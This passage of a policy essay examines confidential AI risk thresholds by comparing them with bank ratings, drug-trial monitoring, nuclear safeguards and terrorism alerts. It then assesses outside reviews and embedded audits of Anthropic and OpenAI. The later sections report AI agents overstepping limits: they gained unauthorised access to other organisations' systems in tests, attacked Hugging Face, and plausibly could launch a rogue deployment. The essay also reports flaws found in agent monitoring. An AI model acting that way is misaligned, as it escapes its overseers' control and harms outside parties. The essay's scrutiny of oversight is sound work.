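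Outside tests also come late. If engineers start using a model in January, the company releases it in July and testers need two months, the public gets the result in September. By then the model may have spent eight months writing the company's code, and thieves may have stolen it. Outsiders cannot run these tests on models that the company never releases. METR's data show a gap between internal and public models.

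A delay matters less in Grossman's markets. A buyer who finds that a diamond is lighter than promised can return it, so a check after the sale is enough to keep the seller honest. An AI company can also offer a refund, but that would not undo a cyberattack carried out with its model. Grossman also discusses warranties for products whose quality is hard to measure but whose failures are obvious, such as a car that breaks down. A developer could similarly pay anyone who demonstrates a capability that it has declared absent, which would give skilled people a reason to look for the capability before criminals found it.

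Tests that outsiders run after a developer's determination can still influence its next one. Athey and colleagues discuss work by the economist Christopher Sleet in which the public receives a noisy signal about a central bank's private information after the bank has acted. The best rule ignores the private information if the signal is poor, but takes the bank's record into account if the signal is precise enough.

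For AI, this suggests giving developers more discretion while outside tests support their past claims, and less after a claim turns out to be wrong. A developer that wrongly declared one model safe might have to give the next one strong protections, whatever its own tests of that model showed. This would give developers a reason to assess the first model carefully, even if they expected to release it months before anyone could check their claim. An honest developer would sometimes lose its discretion after an unlucky mistake, and someone would need the authority to enforce the rule.

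## Regimes outside AI that keep trigger status confidential

Catch limits, inflation targets and epidemic thresholds use published numbers, but many established triggers do not. Bank examiners, drug-trial monitoring committees, nuclear inspectors and counter-terrorism analysts all keep much of their evidence secret, and bank examiners also keep each bank's trigger status secret. All four regimes have had failures that outsiders could later study in some detail.

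### Bank examinations

American bank supervisors use both a public trigger and a secret one. Congress created the public one, called prompt corrective action, in 1991. It depends on a bank's capital, which is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold everything it owned and paid its debts. Banks publish their capital ratios every quarter. In general, a bank whose capital falls below 4 per cent of its assets is "undercapitalized" and must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If a similar measure falls to 2 per cent or less, the regulator must normally close the bank or take control of it within 90 days.

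Suppose a bank has $1 billion of assets and $45 million of capital, a capital ratio of 4.5 per cent. If it loses $10 million on bad loans, its capital falls to $35 million and its assets to $990 million. The ratio is then 3.5 per cent, and the first restrictions apply. Anyone with the bank's quarterly report can do this calculation.

The confidential trigger is the examiners' rating, known as CAMELS. Examiners inspect a bank's books, interview its managers and score it from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Federal rules forbid the bank and its supervisors to publish the rating. Banks with an overall score of 4 or 5 go on the "problem bank list" of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The FDIC publishes only the number of banks on the list and their total assets. In the second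 quarter of 2026, the list included 47 of the 4,238 insured institutions, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026).

Regulators keep the scores secret mainly to prevent bank runs. Depositors who learned that their bank had scored 5 would probably withdraw their money, and the withdrawals could cause the failure of a bank that might have recovered. The published totals hide a small bank's status better than a large one's. If the assets of problem banks jumped by $200 billion in a quarter when only one bank joined the list, people would look for banks of that size.

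Keeping the ratings secret makes sense only if examiners know things that outsiders have not already worked out. DeYoung and colleagues (2001) tested this in *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices* by comparing large American banks' ratings with the extra interest that investors demanded on the parent companies' subordinated debt. A failed company repays this debt only after paying its other creditors, so its holders have a strong reason to watch for trouble. They found that examinations produced new information relevant to the value of the debt, and that prices did not reflect it immediately. Prices did respond to the action that regulators were likely to take, so investors seem to have cared about what regulators would do as well as about the state of the bank.

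Supervisors can have this information and still act on it too slowly. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. The capital rules did not require it to deduct most of these losses, so its capital ratios stayed above the legal thresholds and the public trigger was never met. But its supervisors at the Federal Reserve knew that the bank had 31 open findings, or problems that examiners had told it to fix, about three times the average for similar banks. According to *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*, a news report on the official reviews, the Federal Reserve began work on an enforcement action in August 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed.

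The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded in its own review that supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses as it grew and did not do enough about those they identified. In the covering letter, it admitted that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". The law specified how supervisors should respond to low capital but let them choose how and when to respond to most of their confidential findings.

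Once the bank had failed, there was little left to protect by keeping its supervisory records confidential. According to CCUL, a credit union association, the review included more than two dozen confidential documents, among them examination results and warnings. The Federal Reserve's inspector general published a separate investigation, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), in September. The law on prompt corrective action requires such a review whenever a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund a large enough sum. Supervisors therefore know that outsiders may eventually read what they wrote, though this did not make them act in time at Silicon Valley Bank.

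Publishing the 31 findings in 2022 might have caused the run a few months earlier. A deadline would have been safer. Supervisors would have had to take formal action on any finding still open past the deadline, or explain to another authority why they had not.

### Interim results in drug trials

In a large drug trial, some patients get the drug and others get a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know who got which. A data monitoring committee, made up of doctors and statisticians who are not running the trial, looks at the results for each group while the trial continues. If the drug is clearly helping or harming people, the committee can recommend stopping early. The sponsor (usually the drug's maker) or a steering committee of researchers then decides whether to stop.

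The trial's designers choose the stopping boundary before anyone sees the results. Suppose a heart drug has no effect and the two groups are the same size. After 100 heart attacks, chance alone will produce a split of 60 to 40 or wider about 6 per cent of the time. A committee that looked repeatedly and stopped at the first gap of that size would stop by mistake much more often. The designers might instead schedule two looks and require a gap of at least 30 each time, which means a split of at least 65 to 35 after 100 heart attacks or 115 to 85 after 200. With this boundary, the total chance of stopping by mistake across both looks is below 5 per cent.

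The committee keeps the interim results secret because people who knew them would behave differently. If the drug seemed to be working, patients who suspected they were on the placebo might drop out and get the drug elsewhere. Doctors might stop enrolling people, and the company might adjust the trial to preserve a favorable early result that was due to chance. Outsiders can still infer something about the trigger status, because if a trial continues after a scheduled review, the committee probably did not find a reason to stop it.

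The LIGHT trial shows what can happen when interim results get out. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to know whether Contrave, a weight-loss drug made by Orexigen, caused heart attacks, strokes or deaths from heart disease. AJMC's *From Contrave Saga, Renewed Faith in Trials Built on Trust* describes a trial in which about 9,000 patients would take Contrave or a placebo. A monitoring committee would look at the results after the first 25 per cent of the planned events. The trigger at this look was a safety test that required Orexigen to show that Contrave did not double the risk.

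According to a blog post at NEJM, the New England Journal of Medicine, there had been 94 events by then, 35 on Contrave and 59 on the placebo. With groups of equal size, the ratio of the risks is about 35 ÷ 59, or 0.59. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, is:

0.59 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/35 + 1/59)) = 0.39 to 0.90

The upper end is far below 2, so Contrave easily passed the safety test. The same numbers also seemed to show that the drug prevented heart attacks, but that conclusion was much less reliable. The gap of 24 events would not have crossed the boundary in the example above.

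The results were meant to stay confidential because the trial had to continue in order to answer a stricter question about safety. Orexigen shared them with more than 100 people inside and outside the company. When the FDA found out, it lost confidence in the trial. PACE-CME, a medical education site, reports that the agency required a new trial to check whether Contrave raised the risk by 40 per cent.

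In March 2015 Orexigen published the results in a securities filing, after using them to obtain a patent. MDedge's *No LIGHT shed on CV safety of naltrexone-bupropion* says that the disclosure broke the company's agreement with the FDA, and that the company claimed a 41 per cent reduction in risk. Orexigen's shares rose 32 per cent. BioCentury's *Release of Contrave data validates FDA's demand for second trial* (2015) reported that Steven Nissen of the Cleveland Clinic, who led the study, said the release was "strictly forbidden".

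Most of the apparent benefit had gone by the time half the planned events had occurred. BioCentury's *Orexigen falls after LIGHT update and trial termination* (2015) reports 90 events on Contrave and 102 on the placebo. Subtracting the earlier figures leaves 55 new events on Contrave and 43 on the placebo, so patients on the drug had done worse than those on the placebo since the first look. The steering committee published these numbers in May so that nobody would take Contrave to protect their heart, and ended the trial. A year later, doctors still did not know whether the drug was safe for the heart.

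Orexigen had the interim results because it needed them to apply for approval, but it also stood to gain from publishing them while they looked good. Bruce Psaty, a professor of medicine at the University of Washington, and a co-author proposed that the FDA consider removing this temptation by having monitoring committees send interim results directly to the agency instead of to the company (quoted in Cox 2016).

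### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its staff write a confidential evaluation of each country, using inspection results, the country's own declarations and other information. Publishing these evaluations in full could expose commercial secrets or the layout of sensitive sites, and countries might refuse to admit inspectors if they expected the agency to do so. The IAEA reports its conclusions to its Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states, and publishes a summary.

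According to the summary, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 countries in 2024, and 137 of them had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and places. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of these 137 countries. For another 61, it could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use. It had not found these countries hiding anything, but it had not done enough to rule out undeclared material. An AI developer that "cannot rule out" a capability is in a similar position.

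Sometimes the agency cannot reach even the weaker conclusion. By the end of June 2025, after military attacks on Iran, the IAEA (2025) had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from the country for their safety. According to an EU statement to the Board, the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material Iran had previously declared at several facilities. The IAEA also warns that some older agreements with countries that have very little nuclear material suspend its right to carry out checks there and significantly weaken its conclusions.

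The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decides how to respond to a worrying conclusion. It can demand cooperation or report a country to the United Nations Security Council, but its member governments vote on these steps and may put their alliances first. The Board sometimes makes a confidential report public at the meeting where it discusses it, as it did with a March 2025 report on Iran.

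Inspectors can miss a secret programme for years. In June 2025, the IAEA's director general told the Board that three sites in Iran had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. The agency had found uranium particles at the sites and had been asking Iran about them since 2019. Iran either did not answer or gave answers that were not technically credible, and it tried to clean the sites. The Board had formally requested the full assessment behind the statement, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

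The IAEA's independence did not help it see what Iran had hidden. An outside reviewer of an AI developer could have the same difficulty if the company chose which documents to provide. The reviewer would need to know what the company had left out, just as the IAEA distinguishes declared nuclear material from all nuclear material.

### Terrorism threat levels

Britain and the United States have both published a terrorism threat level while keeping most of the evidence secret. Britain's level, which the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) sets, was at first secret too. On 26 May 2005, six weeks before the 7 July suicide bombings on London's transport network, JTAC lowered the level from "severe general" to "substantial" because it had no intelligence of a current, credible plot.

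Someone leaked a summary of the May assessment to the New York Times. Press reports focused on JTAC's judgement that no group had both the intent and the capability to attack the UK at that time. Few mentioned JTAC's caution in the same summary that an attack "might well be mounted without warning". JTAC had said it knew of no plot, and many people took this to mean there was no danger.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee investigated, and its members could read the secret assessments and question the heads of the agencies. The committee's 2006 *ISC Report* found that lowering the threat level had been reasonable and was unlikely to have affected the chances of preventing the attacks. Transport companies followed a separate level for their own sector, which had not changed, and nobody had told them about the national one. The committee questioned the usefulness of a threat level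 that could change with little or no practical effect. It also recommended that JTAC show the limits of its intelligence more clearly and that the government tell the public more.

The UK government has published the national terrorism threat level since August 2006. MI5's *Threat Levels* page lists five levels, from "low", when an attack is highly unlikely, to "critical", when one is highly likely in the near future. The levels do not require any particular response, but they help the police and the operators of essential services decide how much protection they need. On 30 April 2026, the day after a stabbing in Golders Green in London, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre raised the level from "substantial" to "severe". The UK government's *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026) attributed the change partly to the stabbing and partly to a threat from Islamist and extreme right-wing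 individuals and small groups that had been rising for some time, but did not include the underlying intelligence.

The American system was public from the start. In March 2002 the White House introduced five alert levels, coloured from green to red. Shapiro and Cohen's *Color Bind* (2007) points out that the presidential directive did not explain what "high" or "severe" risk meant. An earlier federal plan had described the intelligence that would justify each of its alert levels, so the government could have done the same here.

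Officials soon gave people reasons to distrust the colours. In February 2003 the administration lowered the level from orange to yellow so that it could return to orange, rather than go to red, when the Iraq war began. That September it promised to raise the level only when it had credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack, but after the London bombings in 2005 it moved public transport to orange without specific, credible information about an attack in the United States. By August 2004, 40 per cent of Americans in one survey thought that increases in the level were at least partly political. President Bush's approval rating rose by about 3 points on average after an increase.

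Local officials gradually stopped responding. Police in Phoenix worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert, in 2002, but not during later ones. The government could not easily prove its alerts were justified, because an alert that frightens off attackers looks the same to the public as a false alarm. In 2009 an official task force split evenly on whether to keep the colours. The government abandoned them in April 2011, after leaving the level unchanged for nearly five years. The homeland security secretary, Janet Napolitano, said the system had "faded in utility" (The Washington Times, 2011).

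The replacement has two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for a more pressing one. The Department of Homeland Security also issues bulletins that give reasons and an end date. Its *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) of 22 June described the threat from the conflict with Iran and expired three months later. A fixed end date, which British threat levels lack, forces officials to reconsider. But officials still decide whether to warn at all. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) criticized the department for issuing no alert after new American and Israeli strikes on Iran.

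Britain's levels are almost as vague as the American colours were, and the public cannot check them either. The British level also did not change between February 2022 and April 2026, so a long period without change does not by itself discredit a system. The most important difference is probably who sets the level. In Britain, analysts set it independently of ministers, and a committee with access to secret papers has examined at least one of their decisions. In the United States, a member of the president's cabinet announced the colour, and the public had no comparable way to check whether it was justified. Other differences between the two countries may also have affected public trust.

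### What takes the place of publication

The four regimes rely on similar substitutes for public sight, though none of them has all of these in a strong form.

| | Who sees the evidence | What they must do | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank ratings | Government examiners | Act on low capital; use their judgement on most other problems | Number and total assets of problem banks; a review after a costly failure |
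| Drug trials | Data monitoring committee | Compare results with the boundary at set times and advise on stopping | Whether the trial continues; usually the results once it ends |
| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA staff, as far as countries allow | Report conclusions to the Board | A yearly summary; some Board reports |
| UK threat level | JTAC | Keep the level under review | The level and general reasons; occasionally an inquiry |

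In each case, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those with the most to gain from a particular answer. A bank does not rate itself, and a drug company does not decide alone whether its results have crossed the boundary. At Anthropic, the company's own officers make the final determination, and the directors, trustees and employees who can read the full evidence are not outsiders either. Outside reviewers could provide this separation if they had enough access and the company could not choose only sympathetic ones.

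The established regimes impose a weaker duty to act than one might expect. The duty is strongest for bank capital, where the indicator is public. Supervisors had far more discretion over how to respond to their confidential findings about Silicon Valley Bank. A drug trial's monitoring committee only gives advice, and the IAEA's Board has to vote before it acts. However, none of the bodies being monitored can change the rule on its own once the evidence looks bad. A bank cannot lower its legal capital requirement, and a drug company that moved a stopping boundary after seeing the results would ruin its trial. An AI developer can rewrite its own framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, although it may have to do so openly.

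Voluntary AI frameworks also do less to ensure that withheld evidence is published later. A drug trial normally ends with a full report, and a sufficiently expensive bank failure leads to an independent investigation whether or not the supervisors want one. Anthropic voluntarily reviewed its first year under its policy and disclosed that some of its evaluations had been inadequate. The main AI frameworks set no general date for releasing withheld evidence and do not require an independent public investigation when a developer wrongly decides that a model has not met a trigger.

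## Reviewers who see the evidence and report to the public

A developer that won't publish its evidence can show it to an outside reviewer, who then tells the public how far to trust the developer's conclusion. Readers still can't check the test results, but they get an opinion from someone who can. The value of that opinion depends on the reviewer's skill, access, and freedom to publish, since a finding of low risk means little if the reviewer could not have published a finding of high risk.

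Unlike a drug trial's monitoring committee, a reviewer of an AI company can explain publicly which arguments are sound, which are not, and how much of the case depends on evidence that readers cannot see.

### What Anthropic's reviewers may write

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy lists four grounds for redacting a public Risk Report: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and the privacy of individuals. The company may also redact for other reasons. It marks each redaction, but warns that many of its reasons will be "very high-level". A reader who sees a redaction labelled "intellectual property" cannot tell whether it covers the cost of a training run or a worrying test result.

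In a "full external review," Anthropic sends the Risk Report to one or more outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It may remove only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights, and not material that is merely sensitive or might leak.

Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days. The comments should cover whether the report has enough information to assess the risks, how good its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. Without revealing the redacted content, the reviewer must also describe the general nature of the redactions, comment on the stated reasons for them, and judge whether they reasonably balance Anthropic's interests and the public's. Finally, the reviewer says whether any redaction is material to a disagreement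 with the report.

The rules do not give Anthropic a veto over the review. Reviewers may not disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but they may publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

The instruction on material redactions has a gap. Suppose a reviewer agrees that a model is below a threshold, but only because of one test that Anthropic has redacted. The redaction is not material to a disagreement, because the reviewer agrees with the report. Readers still need to know that the agreement depends on a test they cannot see. The reviewer is free to tell them, but Anthropic's list does not include this.

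Anthropic chooses the reviewers, after consulting the board and with the Trust's approval. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose income and reputation do not depend entirely on continuing to work with AI companies, which is difficult in such a small field. METR, which has done many of these reviews, takes no payment for them, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it the model access its research needs.

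### When Anthropic must call in a reviewer

Anthropic must complete a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess" whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust makes that judgement.

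This rule is circular because the public most needs a reviewer when Anthropic has wrongly concluded that a model is below the threshold, and that same conclusion removes the duty to have one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company judges 20 models to be below the threshold and is wrong about two of them. The rule requires no review of any of the 20, so it would catch neither mistake. A reviewer could still usefully ask whether the protections were good enough for models that the company had placed above the threshold, but the company would already have made the admission it had the most reason to avoid.

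The test for redactions has a similar flaw, because two of the four parties that can apply it, the officer and the chief executive, approved the report themselves. The wording appears to let any one of the four find a report significantly redacted, so the board or the Trust could do so over the executives' objections. Employees who have read the full text can also complain that the public version leaves out too much. But none of them can start a compulsory review this way unless Anthropic has also concluded that a model is highly capable. A model that crosses only the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons does not meet that condition, however heavily Anthropic redacts the report.

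Even when neither condition is met, the Trust can request a review of all or part of any Risk Report. But the review may be private, in which case the public might learn nothing from it. Anthropic also commissions an outside check about once a year on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That check excludes substance by design, so it could confirm that Anthropic had made a determination on time but not whether the determination was right.

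Anthropic has invited outside review before its rules required it. Several months before Anthropic adopted the present system, METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude models and saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts. Voluntary reviews like this are valuable, but a company can skip them when it expects a bad result.

### The terms METR worked under

METR's freedom to publish has varied widely between projects. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. METR disclosed these restrictions at the top of its post.

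Readers of a review need to know whether the company removed anything, and whether the reviewer's conclusions depend on what it removed. A note with this information is called a redaction summary statement. METR had earlier given similar information less formally, after its evaluation of GPT-5, when METR's Lucas Sato listed the redacted material in an online comment: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background to an interim report. He said that none of it affected METR's conclusions.

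METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It opens with a formal statement from METR that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

In October METR published two more reviews. One came from a pilot at OpenAI, in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives the pilot's terms. The other, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), covers the August Risk Report. The table compares both reviews with METR's May review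 of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report.

| Engagement | Access | Company veto | Redaction rights | Right to reveal redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's February report (May) | The section and other non-public material | Not stated in METR's summary | Not stated in METR's summary | Not stated in METR's summary |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report (May) | The companies' most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and non-public information on their use and monitoring | None over the public report, but a company could withdraw earlier | Each company could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself | Yes; METR used it only for redactions it considered highly relevant |
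| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (October) | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | No veto reported; the reviewers agreed to publish only a broad summary | OpenAI could redact sensitive information | No |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic's August report (October) | The internal Risk Report only | Yes | Anthropic could redact any part | The review states that there were no redactions |

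Reviewers with more access did not have more freedom to publish. At OpenAI, the researchers worked inside the company and wrote a 61-page report for it, but the public got only a broad summary and could not learn whether OpenAI had cut anything. METR read a single document for its review of Anthropic's August report and gave Anthropic a veto, yet readers know the published text was complete.

A veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer may soften a criticism to avoid one. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic commented on their draft, but said they changed none of their conclusions. They also expected better terms in future. METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced a new policy on independent evaluators, and did not have the access the announcement described.

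METR set out a more consistent approach on 14 October. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this approach gave METR the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on redacted information. METR used that right in November, in a wider assessment of Anthropic's research in which the company had redacted some of the key evidence.

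If a reviewer has the right to report an important redaction and doesn't report one, readers who trust the reviewer's judgement of what is important can reasonably assume there wasn't one. In the OpenAI pilot, by contrast, silence could have meant that nothing had been redacted or that the most important finding had been removed.

### Leaving without anyone knowing

According to METR, any company in the Frontier Risk Report could also withdraw for any reason until it had approved the use of its non-public information in the report, and METR would not announce the withdrawal. METR first wrote a private report for each company, so a company could read METR's findings about it before deciding whether to stay.

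Companies that leave silently can make the whole industry look safer than it is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 companies join such an exercise and 20 of them have alarming evidence. Half of those 20 leave, along with four of the other 80. The published report then covers 86 companies, of which 10, or about 12 per cent, have alarming evidence, although the true share is 20 per cent. If the exits were public, readers could correct for this, since 10 of the 14 companies that left, or 71 per cent, had alarming evidence.

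Four companies stayed to the end, but a fifth could have joined and left without readers hearing about it. METR allowed unannounced exits partly to protect its working relationships with the companies, some of which might not have joined otherwise. That is a fair reason in a pilot, but the practice is harder to defend once companies start to cite these reviews as evidence that they keep their promises.

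METR was unusually frank about other effects of those relationships. It had a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. Companies removed some interesting supporting details, which METR did not mention in its redaction statement because the conclusions did not depend on them. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

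A redaction summary statement would not cover most of this, because it lists what the company removed, not what the reviewer chose to leave out. METR's caution about weak claims was reasonable, but readers cannot learn which company has the poorest protections from a report without comparisons.

### What the reviewers found

Cases where reviewers disagreed with the company make the argument for outside review easier to assess. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

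One answer can matter in a small survey. If 19 people say that a model could not replace a researcher and a twentieth leaves the question blank, reporting that "all 20 said no" conceals the only person who might have disagreed. METR also thought the survey had too few respondents, that its questions were too coarse and that its framing could influence the answers. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated responses to such questions. It also criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

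METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. But by the time it wrote the review, its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had done so. METR therefore agreed that the risk was very low, but said Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this.

The conclusion was probably right, but the process behind it was weak and might give a wrong answer for a more capable model. A simple "approved" would have hidden that weakness, which was the most useful part of the verdict. That matters when the trigger is confidential because readers can't see the results and have to rely much more on the company's process.

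METR published its original review together with an updated one that allowed for the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, and advised people to read the original review. In the updated one, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Publishing both reviews is good practice because if a company corrects its report and the reviewer publishes only a review of the corrected text, outsiders won't know that the first version was wrong. METR (2026) had done the same in March, when it reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6.

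Preparing for a reviewer can also expose mistakes. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts with the help of AI. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed some relevant transcripts, which Anthropic staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

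The Frontier Risk Report made public a finding that no single company had volunteered. METR judged that AI agents inside the companies in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think they could make one very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the report, so none of them could have softened this conclusion.

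METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Readers could not verify them either, because they had only the summary. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports the reviewers' explanation that the pilot was never meant to give the public full transparency.

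METR's review of the August Risk Report seems to have followed the pattern of the one in May. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarizes what appears to be this review in one line, saying that METR questioned the methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

Reviewers may also have more material than they can read. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had so many records to examine that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that these agents' analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Because the investigators disclosed this, readers can discount their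 findings accordingly.

### Reviewers inside the company

Reviewers who work inside a company can look for evidence the company did not think to send them. In an embedded assessment, an outside reviewer has employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first to March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host such assessments.

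Charnock and colleagues list four options for what the public might learn from one:

1. nothing about the review;
2. a statement that it took place;
3. a summary report;
4. a detailed report.

Stating only that a review took place could mislead people more than saying nothing, because readers may assume the reviewer was satisfied even if the reviewer found the evidence worthless. A summary, which is as far as the OpenAI pilot went, can correct that impression but may not contain enough detail for another specialist to disagree with it.

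Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. Each would explain what the reviewers examined, what they found and on what evidence, how uncertain they were, and which of their recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would see the report first and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The reviewers would keep editorial control, so the developer could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. They would also say whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. The developer would then publish its own plan for acting on the recommendations.

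They also want the assessments to be continuous, so that reviewers can check whether a fix worked and notice when a safeguard disappears, rather than seeing only how the company behaves during a single visit. Reviewers could see any further information they asked for unless the company had a specific reason to refuse. The company would have to tell them the reason, and they could then report the refusal.

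Companies have understandable objections to these arrangements. Reviewers who work on site will probably see secrets unrelated to the review, and The Straits Times notes that companies worry about reviewers taking such information to rivals. In the OpenAI pilot, OpenAI employees accompanied the reviewers, whose company-issued devices never left the premises. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar precautions, along with background checks and a cooling-off period before reviewers can join a competitor. Companies can take all these precautions without controlling what the reviewers conclude. Companies may also fear that a reviewer will uncover something embarrassing or illegal, but a narrow redaction right should not protect them from that.

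Others want to standardise how much confidence readers should place in a review. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that *Frontier AI Auditing*, the founding framework of the auditing institute AVERI, defines four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose and argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. An Illinois law will require some audits from 2028.

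### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed its first agreements for embedded assessments, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four are research organisations that look for safety problems in AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

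Apollo has the most detailed published terms. It will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge those conclusions.

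Apollo accepted a tighter rule for anything it learns by talking to staff. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety test. Apollo may publish this only if it can establish the fact independently, for example from the test records, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that information is missing, but not that the team skipped a test. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also makes employees' accounts hardest to use when no written record supports them, which is when reviewers need them most.

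METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI says METR will set its own priorities within the limits of that run and the agreed access. ITPro adds that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this sounds much like contract work.

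Critics compared the agreements with the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that in many cases OpenAI approves the research teams' members and chooses which staff they may interview. It also noted that OpenAI can refuse Apollo information on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

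Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a second-hand account that draws on NPR, reports that assessors must involve OpenAI's management before they have a substantive discussion with anyone not on an approved list, and that they can't read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, criticised the limits on conversation, saying that unrestricted interviews "help you find your blind spots". Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, thought the arrangement treated auditors as contractors hired for specific tasks.

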